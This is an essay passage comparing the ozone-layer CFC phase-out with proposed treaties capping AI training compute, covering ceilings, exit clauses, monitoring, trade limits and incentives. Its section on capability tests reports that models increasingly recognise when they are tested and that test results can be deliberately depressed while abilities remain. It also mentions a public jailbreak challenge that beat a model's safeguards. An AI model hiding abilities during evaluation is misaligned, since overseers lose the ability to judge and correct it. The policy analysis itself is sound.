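CFC limits end at zero, apart from exempted uses, because nobody expected CFCs to become harmless. The limits in the AI drafts are meant to be temporary, even if they last for decades. MIRI's possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under international monitoring.

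Finke found no similar conditions in the exit clauses of earlier agreements. Those clauses mostly set out how a country can leave before the goal is met, and do not define success. The ozone treaties let a country leave after four years if it gives notice, but no country has done so. The arms treaties have a worse record. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

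Under Finke's own plan, a new organisation would propose conditions during the first five years. These would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This plan has two weaknesses. Finke's limit does not fall, so if g is 3, the effective compute of the largest legal training run would grow 243-fold in five years and almost 2,200-fold in seven. The parties would be deciding whether to allow more capable models after capability had already risen for years. The deadline also favours any country that wants the limit to end, because such a country could block both the conditions and the extension. Finke recognises that developers might spend the last months before a limit expires preparing to expand.

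Finke would also let a country withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Only about 28 percent of the 86 agreements in a survey he cites have notice periods that short. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, and the departing country must give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. These terms would protect the other members better than Finke's, but a government that feared a rival might be less willing to obey them.

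A falling ceiling and a plan to raise it are compatible if the treaty separates the level of capability that the parties consider safe from the FLOP needed to reach it:

F(t) = S(t) / g^t

Here S(t) is the effective compute that the parties will allow at time t. Suppose that after five years with g = 3, they decide that models with ten times the original effective compute are safe. The new ceiling is 10^25 ÷ 243, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still 24 times lower than the original ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If they instead raised the original ceiling tenfold, they would allow 2,430 times the original effective compute.

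### Capability tests

Governments could avoid much of the work of calculating how fast a compute ceiling must fall if they could limit capability directly. Two models trained with very different amounts of compute can be about equally capable. According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a ceiling of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have prohibited it and allowed GPT-5.

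Finke suggests that an agreement might instead prohibit systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks at a specified level. Such a limit would not need to change as algorithms improved. But nobody has yet defined these capabilities in a way that would withstand determined attempts to evade the rule.

Another problem is that a developer can test a model only after training at least part of it. MIRI explains that forecasts do not solve this. Researchers can predict a large model's loss from smaller runs, but loss does not show whether the model can design a weapon, and the predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI thinks forecasts might become reliable if a treaty had already stopped progress in both.

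Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. Testers may not find the right instructions or tools to bring them out, and Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A poor score therefore does not show that a model lacks an ability. Compute is harder to fake. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a developer who evades a limit by using less compute with the same algorithm gets a less capable model. A developer who makes a model do badly on a test, by contrast, can keep all of its abilities.

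Tests would still be useful alongside a ceiling. The technical body in MIRI's draft could use monitored runs to revise the ceiling, and could also stop a run partway through if the model showed worrying abilities. The parties might also require a pause for tests each time a run's compute doubled, so that no model could become much larger between tests.

Good safety-test results should count for less than bad ones in setting the ceiling. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none found a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had raised its ceiling after the first trial, it would have had to lower it again within a week, and developers would still have any larger models they had trained in the meantime.

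## Why the ozone phase-out worked, and whether compute meets the same conditions

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. But the reduction schedule was only one of several pressures that drove CFCs out of use. Whether a similar schedule would work for training compute depends on which pressures mattered most and whether AI faces similar ones.

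### Results in the atmosphere

The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than production of ozone-depleting substances fell. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects recovery by around 2040 over most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic, and about two decades later over the Antarctic. These dates come from the 2022 assessment. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

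The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, and its peak ozone loss of 36.7 million tons was about a quarter below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole reached 10.5 million square miles in September. A NASA scientist estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak (*Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, The Pulse of NH, 2026).

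Models of a world without controls show much larger benefits. Parker and Young's *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* describes a simulation in which CFC use keeps growing. Late in this century, average ultraviolet radiation is 4.5 times today's level. The radiation stunts plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide, adding 0.8°C of warming. CFCs are also greenhouse gases and add another 1.7°C directly. The International Science Council cites modelling in which the treaty prevents around 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

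These figures show the harm from uncontrolled growth, which is greater than the harm the treaty alone prevented. If CFC use had grown 3 percent a year, it would have reached 28 times its 1987 level by 2100. Governments would surely have acted before then, even without a treaty.

The treaty's exemption for feedstock chemicals has also allowed far more emissions than expected. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of the feedstock would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the paper finds that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. Applying the assumed rate to the amount used in 2000 would have predicted about a nineteenth of today's emissions. The paper estimates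 that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

### Explanations of the phase-out

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the treaty created a market for substitutes by assuring companies that CFC sales would fall. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when they seemed likely again. Jehn, by contrast, argues in an essay on the treaty's lessons for climate policy that the big producers supported a phase-out only after they had found substitutes, and that DuPont pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell them. Both accounts can be true, because the prospect of limits revived the research, and its success made companies more willing to accept deeper cuts.

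Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to the expert panels. Engineers from the industries that used CFCs sat on the panels and kept finding that users could cut CFCs faster than governments had assumed. Governments then tightened the limits, which gave companies a reason to look for further cuts. Charles Sabel and David Victor argue in *Fixing the Climate*, which the International Science Council summarises, that negotiators agreed on little at the start and wrote few detailed instructions, so chemical companies and local regulators had to find solutions by experiment. Mild early penalties for falling behind left room to learn from failures.

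The economist Scott Barrett starts from national interest. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he cites a 1980s US government estimate that the treaty's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from avoided cancers, would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. On these figures, the country would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did.

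Some of the cuts in CFC emissions might have happened without the treaty. In a 1997 study of 61 countries, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the cuts between 1986 and 1989 fitted a model in which each country acts in its own interest. They suggested that the treaty was more symbolic than an example of true cooperation. Rich countries cut more, as the model predicts. The freeze on CFCs began only in July 1989, so most of these early cuts were not legally required.

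Their finding has limits. Companies knew from 1987 that controls were coming and may have cut early for that reason. The study also ends before the hardest part of the phase-out, when countries had to give up the last uses of CFCs and developing countries had to join in. China and India stayed out until governments agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed in November 2026 to provide the fund with $695 million for 2027 to 2029, though $335 million of that is unspent money from earlier years.

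Comparing chemicals helps to separate the schedule's effect from other causes. Methyl bromide, a fumigant, came under the same treaty, with the same panels, fund and trade limits, but its phase-out took years longer than planned. American farmers argued that they could not do without it and, as Jehn recounts, won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", although research had already suggested that replacing it would be fairly easy. The treaty does not cover nitrous oxide, which also destroys ozone and comes mostly from farming. A schedule therefore seems to work well when producers can profit from the change or at least survive it, and less well when an industry expects only losses.

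### Trade limits on countries outside the treaty

In Barrett's explanation, the treaty was still needed for one purpose, which was to keep production from moving to countries that hadn't restricted CFCs. The Protocol's Article 4 therefore banned members from importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, starting in 1990, and from exporting the chemicals to those countries, starting in 1993. The import ban on listed products came later.

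The pressure to join grew with membership. Let T be the value to a country of its trade in the chemicals and the products containing them, m the share of that trade that it does with members, and c the cost of obeying the treaty. If it stays out, it keeps only its trade with other outsiders, worth (1 − m)T. If it joins, it keeps its trade with members and pays the cost, for a total of mT − c. Joining is therefore worthwhile when

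m > (1 + c/T) / 2

If c is a fifth of T, the country gains by joining once members account for 60 percent of its trade. When it joins, m rises for every country still outside. This simple version ignores the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, but it shows how the threat, which was ineffective when there were few members, grew stronger as more countries joined. Eventually hardly any country could ignore it, and members seldom had to carry it out.

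The treaty also required the parties to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards that manufacturers had cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible, because a finished board looked the same to customs officers whether or not it had been cleaned with CFC-113.

Trade in AI chips has some of the features that made Article 4 work. A few companies make the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of such chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that these controls depend on abilities they do not provide. Governments would have to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted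 buyer from renting the same computing power from a cloud company.

Export controls also lack the incentive that Article 4 offered. A country could regain access to CFCs by joining the ozone treaty, but China cannot currently get American chips by limiting its training runs. An AI treaty would have to offer chips in exchange for limits, and the United States would be giving up an advantage it now holds for other reasons.

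The formula also implies that trade pressure fails at any level of membership if the cost of joining, c, is greater than the whole value of the trade, T, because m cannot exceed 1. A small country that imports all its chips would probably join. A country that believes large models will decide the next war may value them above any amount of trade, particularly if it expects to make its own chips soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough to support controls is getting shorter.

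Members would have even more trouble with AI services than they had with circuit boards. A company could train an illegal model abroad and sell its answers over the internet, and no one could tell from the answers how much compute the training had used.

### The CFC-11 emissions after 2012

The clearest test of compliance came after the phase-out was due to end. By 2010 reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero, so the amount in the atmosphere should have fallen steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012.

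They could calculate emissions without asking any government. CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, so if scientists measure how much the atmosphere holds each year, they can work out how much must have been added:

emissions = yearly change in the amount + amount ÷ average lifetime

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about fifty years. The calculation showed that annual emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. The gap between northern and southern concentrations had widened, which placed the source in the northern hemisphere. Other pollutants that reached Hawaii with the CFC-11 pointed to eastern Asia.

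Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search in 2019 with readings from South Korea and Japan. They traced the wind back from each spike in CFC-11 and found that eastern China's emissions of the gas had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because too few stations were near other possible sources. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

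China inspected factories and prosecuted some of the offenders. By 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

This is a success for the treaty, but it depended on favourable circumstances. The rise began about six years before the finding was published. The ozone layer could tolerate the delay because the extra 13,000 tonnes a year was only about 4 percent of CFC-11 emissions at their peak in the 1980s. The offenders seem to have been mostly small businesses evading their own government. Beijing gained little from their savings and had its reputation to protect, so it had good reason to stop them.

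The monitoring still has gaps. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties could not agree on arrangements for new stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the global South. They also discussed HFC-23 because the amount in the atmosphere does not match what countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

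### Detecting a training run

A training run leaves no gas in the air, so the nearest equivalents are electricity use and heat. Power companies already meter large buildings, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study shows how often a test based on electricity use would mistake other computing for AI training.

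Electricity use is also a poor way to detect smaller training runs. The language model BLOOM, trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes, which would not stand out in an ordinary industrial district. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, so its training took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. MIRI's proposed ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, and if it were lowered to offset algorithmic progress, it would soon prohibit runs of BLOOM's size.

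Meters inside the chips would be more precise. In one design, thousands of small security blocks on each chip would count down an allowance and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but nobody has yet built a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such a system, and 4 more years to install it widely enough. Even on the faster timetable of 5.5 years, if the efficiency factor g is 3, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 400-fold before the meters were in place.

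Supporters of a treaty reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect, and that chip meters could meet the standard nuclear inspectors use, which is to make tampering evident even if it can't be prevented. That standard is reasonable when governments have time to correct a violation. After the CFC-11 discovery, factories stopped and emissions fell. But a government that learned of an illegal training run six years later would find that the model already existed, perhaps in many copies. The violator might also be the government itself, in which case no national authority would have an interest in stopping it.

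### National interest and company profits

Barrett's figures for CFCs suggest that the United States should have acted even if no other country did. For training compute, the case for acting alone depends on what kind of danger governments expect.

Suppose two rival countries each plan a very large training run, and each run has a 10 percent chance of causing a global disaster. If the two chances are independent, the total risk is 19 percent. A country that holds back alone reduces it to 10 percent, which could easily be worth losing an advantage. But the chances may not be independent, because the danger may depend on whether anyone knows how to control a model of that size, and that would be the same for both countries. The risk is then 10 percent whether one country trains the model or both do. A country that holds back alone gains time but does not lower the risk, which only a joint limit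 would remove.

A joint limit is also harder to maintain when nobody knows what level is dangerous. Jehn summarises Barrett's 2014 argument that if countries knew exactly how much pollution would cause a climate catastrophe, each would have good reason to stay below that amount as long as the others did. When the amount is uncertain, each is tempted to assume the highest safe figure, and together they may exceed the real one. Governments face the same uncertainty with compute, because estimates of how much training compute is dangerous are largely guesses. States also expect military and economic gains from exceeding a limit on AI, whereas a country that kept making CFCs gained little more than cheaper refrigerators and foam.

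Companies' interests also differ between the two cases. For DuPont, CFCs were one product among many, and it could sell the replacements. AI chips are Nvidia's main business, and it would have no similar product to sell if a treaty limited their use or production. The companies most likely to favour a limit are those that sell small or specialised models, and perhaps the owners of large existing models, if the treaty exempted those models. Their support might help to pass a treaty, but the owners of existing models would have no reason to want the ceiling enforced against their own future models.

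Money for poorer countries would help less with compute than it did with CFCs. The ozone fund paid developing countries to adopt new equipment. Under a compute ceiling, the United States and China would give up the most, and no such fund could compensate them.

### Smaller and specialised AI as a substitute

People bought refrigerators to keep food cold and had no use for the harmful chlorine in CFCs, so manufacturers could remove it and sell much the same product. In AI, usefulness and danger are harder to separate. A model that is better at planning, programming and persuading people is worth more to customers, but also more dangerous if it escapes control or malicious people obtain it. Building a smaller general model avoids some of the danger, mostly because the model is less capable.

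Supporters of a limit can answer that no single gas replaced CFCs either. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to a different solder that made cleaning the boards unnecessary. Similarly, many customers who now use a large general model may need only one of its abilities. A model that predicts protein shapes can be very useful to drug companies without being able to write a computer virus. MIRI's draft leaves room for such work by permitting research on particular uses and allowing exceptions to its ceiling.

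This is a good answer for buyers with a defined task, but a weaker one for companies and armies that are paying for a system that can take on tasks nobody has specified yet.

Exceptions for specialised models could also grow, as the feedstock exemption did. A developer might train a large model on biology and then find that, with a little extra training, it writes good software. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring regular tests of exempt models for general abilities.

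### When invention weakens the limit

The most hopeful lesson people draw from the ozone treaty is that a firm deadline makes companies inventive. DuPont's return to substitute research supports this, and there is some evidence for it in AI. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had made with slower connections to comply with American export rules, and its engineers compensated by redesigning how the chips exchanged data. Much of that work saved time without reducing the number of operations, so it shows that engineers respond to restrictions but is weaker evidence of how a FLOP limit would affect them.

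If a compute ceiling does stimulate invention, its effect depends on what people invent. For chemicals, the relationship is roughly

cooling = efficiency × weighted tonnes

The harm comes from the weighted tonnes, which the treaty limits. When engineers improve the efficiency, people get more cooling from the same tonnes or the same cooling from fewer. The damage stays within the limit, and the next cut becomes easier to accept. For AI, using the measure of effective compute, it is

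effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

The treaty again limits the last term, training compute, but here the harm comes from the left-hand side, the finished model's capability. An invention that triples efficiency lets a developer at the compute limit train a model with three times the effective compute. Like DuPont, the developer has adapted to the limit, but this adaptation weakens the protection the limit provides.

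Whether a ceiling would defeat itself, as critics sometimes conclude, depends on the size of the effect. The table shows the effective compute of the largest lawful run after three years, as a multiple of today's, assuming that the ceiling starts at the size of the largest current run and that without a treaty the largest run would keep growing fivefold a year.

| Rule | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises fivefold each year |
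|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3,375 | 15,625 |
| Fixed ceiling | 27 | 125 |
| Ceiling cut to a third each year | 1 | 4.6 |

Suppose that efficiency would have tripled each year without a treaty, but that a fixed ceiling on compute leads developers to improve efficiency fivefold each year. After three years, effective compute could grow 125-fold under the ceiling, compared with the 27-fold its drafters would have expected and 3,375-fold without the ceiling. Efficiency would have to rise 15-fold each year for the ceiling to make no difference. So invention can weaken the limit, as the critics say, without making it useless.

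The falling ceiling fails more gradually. Its drafters chose cuts that were meant to hold capability constant, but after three years capability has risen 4.6-fold because the cuts encouraged developers to find better methods. The parties would have to make deeper cuts, which would give developers still more reason to save compute.

A ceiling may not speed up progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it might slow progress instead, because AI researchers need compute to find better methods. DuPont's chemists, by contrast, did not need large quantities of CFCs to find a replacement.

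The learning process that Parson, Sabel and Victor admire could work against a compute treaty. When engineers on the ozone panels told competitors how to do without CFCs, every company that copied them reduced the damage. If AI engineers met to share the best ways of training within the ceiling, they would spread the methods that make the ceiling too loose. The parties could still share ways to build specialised models, detect illegal training runs and make models easier to control.

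Methods for controlling AI models are the closest counterpart to the substitutes for CFCs. If developers could make a highly capable model reliably safe, they would have separated its usefulness from its danger, and governments could allow larger training runs. But a FLOP ceiling rewards only savings in compute. A developer who makes a model twice as safe gets no extra allowance, whereas under the ozone treaty a company that switched to a chemical with half the ozone-depleting potency could sell twice as many tonnes. Governments could allow larger runs for developers who proved their models safer, but only if inspectors could measure safety nearly as reliably as chemists measure the potency of a gas.
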